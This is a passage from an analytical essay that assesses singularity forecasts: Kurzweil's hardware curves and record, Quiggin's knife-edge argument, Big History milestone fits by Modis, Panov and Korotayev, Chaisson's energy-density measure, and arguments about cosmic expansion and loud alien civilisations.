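Kurzweil anticipated this sort of complaint. If his estimate for the brain were a thousand times too low, he wrote, the singularity would come only about eight years later. An estimate a million times too low would delay it by about fifteen years, and one a billion times too low by about twenty-one. The delay is short because, as with Moravec's forecast, a factor of a thousand is only ten doublings. But ten doublings take eight years only if each takes less than ten months. If each took two and a half years, the same error would delay the singularity by twenty-five years.

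### How the hardware has done

Kurzweil correctly predicted that a supercomputer would reach 10^16 calculations a second early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

His forecast of how much computing 1,000 dollars would buy has done worse. The graphics card that reaches Moravec's 10^14 calculations a second costs somewhat more than 1,000 dollars in 2001 prices. The same card can do perhaps thirty times as many of the low-precision calculations that AI programs mostly use. Counting these is fairer, because Kurzweil's projection for the years after 2000 assumed neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. By that measure, 1,000 dollars buys roughly 10^15 calculations a second in 2026, while his curve predicted 10^17. His curve passed 10^15 around 2020, so the hardware is about six years behind it, or about ten if only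 ordinary calculations count.

The six-year lag matters mainly because it is growing. Calculations per dollar on graphics processors have been doubling every two to three years, while the curve now requires a doubling every ten or eleven months. Part of the progress since 2005 came from a one-time switch from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, a kind of gain Kurzweil correctly predicted. If 1,000 dollars buys 10^15 calculations a second now and the figure doubles every two years, it will reach 10^26 around 2099.

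So the trend in price and performance no longer supports 2045. The date could still be right, because the calculation leaves out two things that could make up the difference. Programmers keep finding methods that get the same result from less computing, and machines that can do research might speed up chip design. How much either would help depends on the returns to research, which a curve fitted to 49 old machines doesn't measure.

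More calculations per dollar do not always make a task finish sooner. The economist John Quiggin discussed Kurzweil's book in a 2005 blog post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*. Robb Lutton, whose company had sold image-processing software to printers for thirteen years, replied that his customers' work had doubled in speed about once a decade, because memory and disks had improved far more slowly than processors. He added that better software had contributed more than faster machines.

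### Computing power and intelligence

In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware as fast as a brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for thinking like one, which is why his forecast includes the decade of software work. His forecast for 2045 is less careful. It treats a billion times as much computation as a billion times as much intelligence, though no one has shown that the two rise together.

If each doubling of computation instead adds a fixed amount to what a system can do, a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings, would add thirty such amounts. That might still be enough to transform the world, depending on the size of each step, but "a billion times more intelligent" would be the wrong description. Weather forecasting works roughly this way, since each extra day of useful prediction requires vastly more computing. Other problems are solved suddenly when someone finds a better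 method. The total calculations per second are the same in both cases, so they are a poor measure of what the machines of 2045 could do.

The best-known criticism of the forecast concerns its allowance for software. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had set up an institute for brain research, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because researchers had barely begun.

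Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow, for a reason they called the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that as scientists understand a natural system better, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. A chip contains billions of identical transistors, so an engineer who understands one understands them all. But in the brain, they wrote, evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job.

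This is Hanson's old worry about Yudkowsky's speed explosion, applied to neuroscience. The tools of brain research can improve exactly as fast as Kurzweil's curve predicts even if understanding of the brain does not.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not appear to have read the book whose title he was mocking. His main argument was that the genome, which contains the brain's inherited design, is too small to describe 100 trillion connections one by one. It holds about 800 million bytes, or roughly 50 million after compression, and he attributed about half of that to the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns that experience then fills in, so scientists have much less to decipher than Allen and Greaves supposed.

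The argument shows that the brain can't have a separate inherited design for every circuit. But the length of a description is a poor measure of how hard the thing described is to understand. The genome works only inside a growing body, and much of the brain's construction depends on the chemistry of the cell. A biologist who had memorised all 25 million bytes would still not know how the brain reasons. The complexity brake has held up well as a claim about brain science, and nobody has reverse engineered a human brain.

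This argument against human-level AI has held up badly. The language models of the 2020s came from the last of the three routes, building from scratch. Their designers borrowed a very rough idea of the neuron, trained large networks on enormous amounts of text, and got abilities they could not fully explain. Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from, and his critics mistakenly thought that scientific understanding had to come first. His forecast for 2029 may therefore come true even though his reasoning was wrong, which would be little evidence for the method behind his 2045 forecast.

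### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin's objection would apply even if computers kept improving on schedule. Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, thought Moore's law was the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously, and asked how a thousandfold fall in the price of computing over twenty years would affect an economy. If computers went on doing the same things at almost no cost, computing would contribute less and less to growth, and the economy would advance only as fast as everything else, where progress had been slowing for decades. He noted that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier. Alternatively, digital technology might keep taking over other activities, as it had photography and music, and each would begin to improve as fast as computers. He estimated that technical progress in communications had jumped from 4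 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is ε and the price is P, spending on computation varies as P^(1−ε). When the price falls a thousandfold, an elasticity of 0.9 halves spending and one of 1.1 doubles it. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending rises about thirtyfold, and computing soon dominates the economy. Only a value very close to 1 keeps growth at its usual rate of about 3 per cent a year, so Quiggin called the situation a knife-edge. In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be a little above 1. He concluded that the singularity was still best treated as science fiction, but that even a small chance of such growth was worth planning for.

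Quiggin has since republished the argument twice. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), which appeared in October, is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), published in late November, he applied the argument to the companies building data centres. He wrote that coding and mathematics might change radically while other fields hardly change, in which case investors would lose most of their money. He found this "a bit more plausible" than a takeover of the economy by AI, but added that no one could tell for sure.

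The elasticity argument is a good reason not to infer economic transformation from computer prices alone. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the elasticity depends on what computers can do. A firm that needs a limited number of spreadsheets will stop buying once it has them, but if machines could do any job, employers could spend on computing any of the money they now pay in wages. Quiggin accepts this, writing that superintelligent agents would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. Decades of data on demand for ordinary computing are therefore weak evidence about demand after the transition Kurzweil predicts.

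### His record

In 2010, Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of the 147, or 86 per cent, as correct or essentially correct.

How accurate Kurzweil's predictions look depends on how strictly one reads them. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he wrote that by 2009 computers would disappear, glasses and contact lenses would project images onto the retina, and people would have fast wireless connections everywhere. Wireless access had spread widely by 2009, so a lenient judge might count that prediction as mostly right. But the retinal displays had not arrived, and people still carried their computers. He tends to be right about the direction of a technology but early about when ordinary people will use it, which matters for his 2029 forecast because it is a claim about timing.

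His economic forecasts are easier to check because governments publish the figures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* compared them with American economic growth from 2002 to 2024 and found no acceleration. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged that this productivity puzzle was a "sticking point" for his thesis.

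Kurzweil kept both dates in that book but lowered his estimate of the brain's computing speed to about 10^14 calculations a second, a hundredth of his 2005 figure. By the new estimate, a good graphics card already matches a brain, so the milestone he had set for around 2020 arrived only a few years late, even though hardware fell behind his curve. He had reasons for the revision, and Moravec had also estimated 10^14 in 1998. Still, Kurzweil lowered the target after seeing the result, so reaching it is not a very demanding test of his forecast.

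The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a prominent sceptic, has moved most of the way towards Kurzweil's view. He answered the 2005 book in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), where he allowed that superintelligent AI might exist in a century but thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed. In September 2026 he wrote that the singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the post at length. Aaronson no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. He imagined sending the recent news back twenty years, asked whether his younger self would have taken it for the beginning of a singularity, and answered "yes, absolutely".

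The psychologist Gary Marcus disagrees. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he dismissed similar announcements by Altman and Musk in July 2026 and complained that nobody knows what "singularity" means. Kurzweil's definition is at least specific enough to rule out these claims, because human intelligence has plainly not expanded a billionfold. Aaronson is describing the start of a process, while Kurzweil dates the singularity by the result of that process.

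### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has also bet money on 2029. In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, an early software entrepreneur who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, bet him that no computer would pass for human before 2030. Each man put up 10,000 dollars, and the winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice.

They agreed on a version of the Turing test that is much harder than the usual short chat. Three judges each interview one machine and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

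The bet runs until the end of 2029. Chatbots can already fool people in conversations of a few minutes, but a judge with two hours can come back to earlier answers and probe for knowledge that no single person would have. To win, a machine would have to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses, typing at human speed and failing at sums it could do instantly. Developers have little commercial reason to build such a machine. Kapor could therefore win even if machines outperform people at most intellectual work by then. Kurzweil could also win with a machine that imitates people well but still falls short of the top experts he requires it to match.

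## From 2002: dating the singularity from the history of the universe

Kurzweil also looked for his law far outside computing. A chart in his 2005 book runs from the birth of the Milky Way to the Internet, and the gaps between its turning points shrink from billions of years to decades. Researchers in Big History, the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one sequence, have used such charts to calculate a date for the singularity. They list the major transitions, measure the gaps between them and extend the pattern to the point where the gaps vanish. According to *The Singularity in Big History*, the approach is attractive because today's rapid change may continue a very long trend. The method needs no estimate of the brain's computing power, because computers appear only among the last items on the list.

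### Two lists of milestones

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) supplied the dates behind one version of Kurzweil's chart. Modis's first list came from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics said the choice of events could be biased. He then gathered 13 lists with 302 dates in total, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He sorted the dates into clusters and took each cluster's peak as a milestone, which gave him 28. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and kept the other 27.

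The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a separate list of 20 in Moscow in November 2003. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the two lists. In shortened form they run as follows, with Modis's dates in years before 2000:

| Period | Modis, also used by Kurzweil | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 billion years ago | Milky Way (10 billion), Earth and life (4 billion), cells with nuclei (2 billion), multicellular life (1 billion) | Life (4 billion), oxygen crisis (1.5 billion) |
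| 1 billion to 10 million | Cambrian explosion and land plants (430 million), first mammals and birds (210 million), flowering plants (139 million), primates (55 million), first hominids (28.5 million), orangutans (16.5 million) | Cambrian explosion (550 million), reptiles (235 million), mammals (66 million), apes (22.5 million) |
| 10 million to 100,000 | Split from chimpanzees (5.1 million), stone tools (2.2 million), *Homo sapiens* (555,000), fire (325,000), human DNA types diverge (200,000), burial of the dead (105,700) | First hominids (4.4 million), stone tools (1.8 million), fire (650,000), symmetrical stone tools (400,000), Neanderthal culture (125,000) |
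| 100,000 to 3,000 | Rock art (35,800), fire-starting (19,200), farming (11,000), wheel and writing (4,907) | Advanced hunting tools and art (40,000), farming (10,500), first states (5,500) |
| Last 3,000 years | Greek democracy and Buddha (2,437), zero and decimals (1,440), Renaissance (539), industrial revolution (225), modern physics (100), DNA, transistor and nuclear energy (50), Internet and human genome (5) | Empires and new philosophies (800–500 BCE), Middle Ages (400–630 CE), printing and manufacture (about 1500), steam and electricity (1830s), information economy (1950), end of the Soviet bloc (1991) |

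No one has an agreed measure of complexity, so Modis inferred it from the timing. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are about equally important, the complexity that each one adds is

ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the shared importance and ΔT is the gap that follows. A milestone with a gap of a hundred years after it therefore counts for ten times as much complexity as one with a gap of a thousand. In this scheme rising complexity is simply another name for shrinking gaps.

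### Gaps that add up to a date

Suppose that the first gap lasts G years and that each later gap is a fixed fraction r of the one before. The whole series then lasts

G + Gr + Gr² + … = G/(1 − r)

which is finite for any r below 1. Panov found that each phase of evolution was on average 2.67 times shorter than the last, so r is 1/2.67, or about 0.375. His first gap, from the origin of life to the oxygen crisis, is 2.5 billion years. Dividing 2.5 billion by 0.625 gives 4 billion years. Life began about 4 billion years ago, so the series ends roughly now. Panov calculated the end as 2004.

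How well does the fixed ratio fit his own list? With the start at 4 billion years ago and the end in 2004, it gives these dates:

| Transition | Panov's date, years before 2004 | Fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Cambrian explosion | 550 million | 560 million |
| First hominids | 4.4 million | 11 million |
| Farming | 10,500 | 30,500 |
| Printing and manufacture | 500 | 600 |
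| Information economy | 54 | 84 |

The ratio misses farming by almost a factor of three, which on a chart that covers billions of years looks like a small wobble.

Korotayev, a historian and mathematical modeller in Moscow, fitted a curve to the rate of change, meaning one divided by the gap in years. For the 27 milestones of Modis and Kurzweil his best fit was

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003

where y is the number of transitions per year and t is the calendar year. For Panov's list it was

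y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01

Both exponents are so close to 1 that he dropped them. With the first constant rounded to 2, the formula is easy to check against history. It gives one transition per billion years at two billion years before the singularity date, one per millennium at two thousand years before it, and one per century at two hundred years before it.

These curves are hyperbolas that become infinite in 2029 and 2027, and Korotayev criticised Kurzweil for calling the same pattern exponential. The 1960 population equation has the same shape and becomes infinite in late 2026. Korotayev found the agreement between the equations striking but warned against giving too much weight to the nearly identical dates, which he attributed largely to coincidence.

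### Choosing the events

Panov's list yields 2004 by his calculation and 2027 by Korotayev's, so the choice of technique alone moves the date by 23 years. Almost all the information about the year comes from the last few gaps between milestones, because the early dates are too imprecise. Nobody knows the date of the first cell to within a million years. With Panov's ratio of 2.67, the gap from 1500 to 1835 alone puts the end of the series in 2036, the gap from 1835 to 1950 in 2019, and the gap from 1950 to 1991 in 2016.

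Those last few events also depend most on one person's judgement. Modis added his own list to the other twelve partly because they neglected the twentieth century. Only Sagan's list covered it, but his format, which compresses the history of the universe into one calendar year, was too coarse to separate recent events.

People know recent history in more detail than ancient history, and they divide it more finely. Panov gives the collapse of the Soviet bloc the same rank as the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appeared. Specialists in the distant past divide it differently. Boyer, the biochemist, named eleven milestones between 4 billion and 2.1 billion years ago, including several new kinds of microbial chemistry, while Panov lists only the origin of life in that period.

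This habit could make a singularity appear in the data even if nothing in the world were accelerating. Suppose someone names two or three events from the last hundred years, two or three more from the rest of the last thousand, and so on for every tenfold step back in time. The gaps between events will shrink by a roughly constant ratio towards the present, and a hyperbola fitted to them will become infinite soon after the list ends. Panov's list has a little over two events for each tenfold step, and the one Kurzweil used has about three. Modis also sorted his 302 dates into intervals that lengthen by a steady ratio into the past, so his clusters were likely to be spaced in the same way.

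If that explanation is right, forecasters in different periods should find singularities close to their own time, and some have. In a 1909 essay, the American historian Henry Adams calculated a date of 1921, though another version of his calculation gave 2025. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko calculated 1981. Panov's date was a few weeks away when he presented it.

Korotayev had similar doubts and still objects to many of the descriptions and dates. He was persuaded because Modis and Panov had worked independently, from entirely different sources, and had produced rather different lists that fit almost the same equation. That makes copying or coincidence unlikely, but the two could still share a bias, since people who remember the recent past better will produce the same curve from different sources.

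He also relied on how closely the curves fit. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, is 0.999 for both lists. But the rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred million from one end of the list to the other, so even large errors barely lower R². Individual gaps in the Modis and Kurzweil list imply values from about 1.3 to 3 for the constant that Korotayev sets at 2.054. A hyperbola fitted to the same 27 dates with its end fixed in 2100 instead of 2029 still has an R² of about 0.998. The data therefore support a strong tendency for listed events to crowd towards the present, but provide very little evidence about which year in this century the crowding ends.

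### The same points on an S-shaped curve

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the dates that Kurzweil borrowed. He plotted the complexity added at each milestone against the milestone's number in the sequence, and fitted two curves to the data. In the exponential fit, each gap between milestones is 2.13 times shorter than the last. Plotted against calendar time, this fit is another hyperbola, and its remaining gaps (13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 years and so on) add up to about 25 years. In the logistic fit, total complexity follows an S-shaped curve, and the amount added per milestone follows a bell curve. The bell curve peaks at about 1990, after which the gaps lengthen to 38, 45, 69 and 124 years.

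He preferred the logistic curve for three reasons. It fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 per cent for the alternative. He expected complexity to behave like a population competing for limited resources, because a system with too many connections loses its ability to adapt. The alternative also seemed absurd to him, since it implied that people alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that could ever happen.

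The third reason shows that the exponential must break down at some point, which every modeller of a hyperbola accepts, but it doesn't show that this had happened by 1990. The statistical reason is weaker than it sounds because the two curves are nearly identical until the last few milestones. Modis had only one entry for each of those, so he assigned them an average error instead of measuring one. When he tried the logistic curve on another researcher's list of 13 events, it peaked around 1860. Because his own bell-shaped curve is symmetrical, he also drew the strange conclusion that the universe is about halfway through its life and has roughly 15 billion years left.

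The two curves made different forecasts, which Modis compared with events twenty years later in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic put the next one around 2033. (The original article said 2038, apparently because it counted from 2000 instead of from the last milestone in 1995.) Korotayev's curve has a similar problem if it is read as a forecast. Starting from 1995, it predicts transitions on the scale of the Renaissance in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and infinitely many more before the end of 2029.

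An enthusiast could answer that neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012 and that large language models arrived around 2020, and count these as separate milestones. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) treats AI as a single milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet. The method has no rule for choosing between these counts, so a forecaster who also decides what qualifies as a milestone can hardly be wrong about the next one.

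The S-shaped forecast has not done well either, though, by Modis's own count. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and dates AI to 2023, ten years before the forecast in his update. From the Renaissance onwards, the gaps between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so they stopped shrinking for a while in the twentieth century and then shrank again.

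The peak of the bell curve has also moved. The new fit puts it between the Internet and AI, or at about 2015 if converted to a date using his 2002 method. The lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but the peak has moved forward 25 years in 24 years, as one would expect when fitting a bell curve to something that is still rising. Every data point in both papers lies on the rising side, so the new fit's high R² of 0.98 measures only how well the curve matches the rise, and the decline is entirely extrapolated.

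Modis now expects the next cluster of innovations around 2050, probably in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and thinks it will add less complexity than AI did. He goes further than in 2002 and suggests that complexity itself may soon fall. He compares this to cream poured into coffee, which looks simple at first, intricate as it swirls and simple again when fully mixed. The milestones do not support this suggestion, because his formula measures how much complexity each milestone adds, and total complexity still rises when the additions get smaller.

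### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Korotayev interprets the singularity as an inflection point, where a long acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, and he rejects using his curve to predict what follows the singularity date. He thinks the slowdown began decades before that date. His main evidence is that world population stopped following a hyperbola in the early 1970s and moved towards an S-shaped curve, so he expects the pace of major transitions to follow a similar path.

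He supports the connection with calculations by Alexey Fomin. In the human part of Panov's list, population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one transition and the next, and the gaps shrank by a factor of between 2.5 and 2.8. The proposed cause is the same loop between people and technology that Alexander described in his essay on the population equation. If population N multiplies by a fixed factor α with each transition, and n counts the transitions, then

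N = k·α^n

where k is a constant. When N follows the hyperbola C/(t* − t), with C another constant and t* the date of the singularity, this gives

dn/dt = (1/ln α)/(t* − t)

So hyperbolic population growth produces a hyperbolic rate of transitions with the same end date.

This is the best part of the case, because it gives the curve a cause that does not depend on anyone's memory. But it covers only the human era, and the curve supposedly runs back through billions of years without inventors. It also assumes that inventors are people. If machines take over research, a slowdown in births no longer implies a slowdown in inventions.

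Big History scholars disagree about how to interpret the date. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) expects a crucial global turning point near the middle of the century, based on calculations by Panov, Kurzweil and the Australian economist Graeme Snooks. Korotayev replied that Snooks and Kurzweil had never calculated such a date from the curve, and that Panov had arrived at 2004 and then studied the slowing of scientific progress.

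Korotayev republished his analysis as *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). In an interview with IQ.HSE, a research magazine of his university, he said that a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that the world was now decelerating. He has also added a second forecast, in which a new wave of acceleration begins in 2030 and reaches its own singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. Rapid change in the 2030s could therefore count as support for him, although the 2018 paper alone implies a long slowdown.

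A slowdown in this sense would still leave much to discover. David LePoire, whom Korotayev cites, points out that at the midpoint of an S-shaped learning curve, only half of all discoveries have been made. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* suggests that slower change might be a relief, because rapid change makes equipment obsolete, encourages short-term investment and leaves too little time to test new technology before people use it.

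### Chaisson's energy measure

Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Harvard, avoids the problem of choosing events by measuring something physical. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, takes the energy that flows through a system each second and divides it by the system's mass. Total energy would be a poor guide to complexity, because a star handles far more of it than an amoeba. The Sun gives off 4 × 10^33 ergs a second, but it has a mass of 2 × 10^33 grams, so only 2 ergs a second pass through each gram. These are some of his values, with a conversion to watts per kilogram:

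| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Recently evolved plants | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Human body | 20,000 | 2 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 |
| Laptop | 280,000 | 28 |
| World society | 500,000 | 50 |
| Car | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Boeing 747 | 27,000,000 | 2,700 |

The figure for society is the world's energy use, about 18 trillion watts, divided by the mass of all the people, not counting their buildings and roads. Chaisson also estimates how it rose over time, from 30,000 for hunter-gatherers to 100,000 for early farmers and 2 million for people in the most developed countries today. Over 14 billion years, the values rise faster in biological evolution than in the physical evolution of stars and galaxies, and faster still in human culture.

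This measure of complexity gives some obviously implausible results. In a reply printed with the chapter, Modis called it the best attempt he had seen, but he doubted that anyone would accept that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. By Chaisson's figures, riding a bicycle is also four times as complex as playing the violin. An old-fashioned 60-watt light bulb weighing 30 grams uses 2,000 watts per kilogram, over a hundred times as much as a brain. Chaisson warns that the measure does not track intelligence, which limits its use for questions about machine intelligence.

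He accepts that a technological singularity is approaching, in the loose sense of a major evolutionary milestone. By his measure, machines are gaining on people, and the combined curve for society and machines rises faster than an exponential. He gives no date because chance always plays a part in evolution. He also says his data can't show whether machines will dominate people, merge with them or live beside them. He thinks coexistence is quite possible, as when plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit.

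Chaisson concludes that the coming transition is "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities", such as the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the birth of language. The energy figures show that rapid rises have happened before, but they don't measure how significant each event was. They also don't test Good and Vinge's claim that this transition is different because its products could design their own successors. Chaisson's conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of the earlier events on his list changed the whole surface of the planet.

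## From 2005: what cosmic accounts expect after machine intelligence emerges

Most forecasts about the Earth stop at superintelligence. Writers who treat the singularity as one stage in the development of the universe go further, because a sequence that leads from atoms to cells, brains and machines should have a next stage. Some expect intelligence to spread through space, others expect it to withdraw into smaller and denser computers, and a few have suggested that it will wait for the universe to cool. Astronomers can partly check these forecasts about the distant future now, because any civilisation elsewhere that built thinking machines a billion years ago should already have reached the next stage.

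### Kurzweil's sixth epoch and its forerunners

Kurzweil's six epochs differ in what carries information. Atoms and molecules carry it in the first epoch, DNA in the second, nervous systems in the third and technology in the fourth. The fifth begins with the singularity, when human thought merges with machines. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from the Earth and reorganises matter and energy into the best computers that physics allows. Kurzweil wrote that the pace of this epoch depends on whether anyone finds a way round the speed of light.

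He also concluded that humanity is probably alone in the universe. He estimated that a civilisation needs only a few centuries to go from its first radio to expanding at nearly the speed of light. If other civilisations existed, they would be unlikely to all reach that point at the same time, so some should be millions of years ahead of ours, and their work should be easy to see.

Hans Moravec had described a similar future in *Robot* (1999). The descendants of industrial robots leave the Earth and compete for matter, expanding in all directions at close to the speed of light. Machines at the frontier still do physical work. Behind them, others pack the captured matter into ever more compact computers, until nearly all activity is thought. Moravec expected expansion and miniaturisation to happen together, although later writers treated them as alternatives.

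The physicist Frank Tipler had already used self-copying machines to argue against the existence of aliens. He calculated in 1980 that such machines could occupy the Galaxy within 300 million years, and since none are here, he inferred that nobody had built them. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build machines that might consume a galaxy. Their answer works only if every civilisation is wise, and most later explanations for the lack of any sign of aliens have a similar difficulty.

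In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler assumed that the universe will one day collapse and argued that life, once it had spread everywhere, could steer the collapse to get unlimited energy. Computation would then speed up so quickly that an infinite amount would fit into the finite time left, much as infinitely many doublings fit into Yudkowsky's four years. In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which makes a collapse unlikely.

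### What it would cost to reach other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what expansion into space would require under known physics. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task a person can perform. The essential cargo is a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from local material. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree, so they allowed 30 grams for a replicator, including the AI that controls it. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design.

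The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that robots build from Mercury. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels, which power mining. Five years later, the mined material is in orbit as new collectors, which power more mining. This feedback loop takes Mercury apart in about 31 years, with most of the planet mined in the last four.

A fixed launcher gives each probe its speed, so the probe needs fuel only for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg compared three kinds of rocket:

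| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title is the time needed to launch the fusion probes. Each probe needs 9 × 10^20 joules, so 1.52 billion probes need 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The launcher wastes half the energy it receives, so it must be supplied with twice that amount. The swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output, or about 1.3 × 10^26 watts, which makes the launch time 21,600 seconds, or six hours. Faster probes reach more galaxies because the expansion of the universe keeps distant galaxies out of reach of slower ones.

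On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of copying are therefore enough to occupy nearly every reachable star.

Armstrong and Sandberg admitted that their assumptions about rockets and dust were the most vulnerable. To stop from half the speed of light, a fission probe must start out a million times as heavy as its payload. That ratio grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower, so a 10 per cent slower exhaust would more than quadruple the probe's starting mass. Dust could be a greater problem. They aimed 40 of the fastest probes at each galaxy because dust would destroy about 30 out of 31 over the longest distances. If the dust were ten times as dense, only one in 700 trillion would arrive. The size of the replicator matters much less, since even 500-tonne machines would increase the time needed to collect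 the energy to only 900 to 11,400 years.

The same calculation also gives the number of galaxies that could have sent probes here. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. If they left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed, they could have come from 388 million. The absence of visitors is therefore harder to explain than it would be if they could have come only from our own galaxy.

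However few resources expansion takes, someone must want to do it. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that within any large civilisation, some groups would want to settle new places and others would want to escape their rulers. The rulers might send police probes ahead to prevent escapes, and even a civilisation with no use for the universe might occupy it to stop a rival from doing so. The argument holds if just one of these motives is strong enough in one group.

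### Loud civilisations and the early date of humanity

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Yudkowsky's infinity in 1996, later used the lack of any sign of alien civilisations to estimate how common expanding ones are. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls a civilisation loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies. The argument doesn't rely on any theory of machine intelligence or on anyone's plans. In Earth's history, species and cultures that spread into empty territory have tended to outnumber those that stayed at home, and the same selection could apply to civilisations in space.

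Their evidence for loud civilisations is that humanity seems to have appeared very early. Suppose life must pass n hard steps to reach our level, and each step would normally take much longer than a planet lasts. The chance of passing them all within a time T is then proportional to T^n.

Earth's history gives a rough value for n. On a planet that happens to complete the hard steps, they are spread about evenly over the time available. If Earth is habitable for 5.4 billion years and has passed e steps, the average gap is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left here, and using that as the average gap gives an e of 3.9. Using the roughly 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and life beginning gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues used 6 as a middle value in their model and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

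With n = 6, a planet that lasts ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small stars can last hundreds or thousands of times as long as the Sun, so most civilisations should arise around them in the distant future. Humans, who live near a short-lived star 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, are therefore surprisingly early. But if loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that sees an empty sky must arise before that happens.

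Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that people might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The sky could still look empty to us if these civilisations expand fast enough. If space were not growing, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible to us for a billion years before its ships arrived. At 99 per cent of light speed, it would be visible for only about ten million years, and few observers would live during that period.

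The modellers used the silence to set the expansion speed, so it cannot also count as evidence for the model. The remaining support is the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early, which depends on whether planets of small stars can host complex life. Many of these planets are exposed to flares and always keep the same side facing their star. If only planets of stars like the Sun are suitable and n is small, humanity isn't particularly early and there is no puzzle. Hanson and colleagues answer that this limit assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, and nobody knows whether it must.

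They also concluded that if loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones, there can be many quiet ones only if very few become loud. For even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our Galaxy, the chance of becoming loud must be below about 1 in 10,000. They considered so low a chance a bad sign for humanity's future, though a writer who thinks that civilisations have somewhere better to go would consider it a good sign.

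### Smart's argument for inner space

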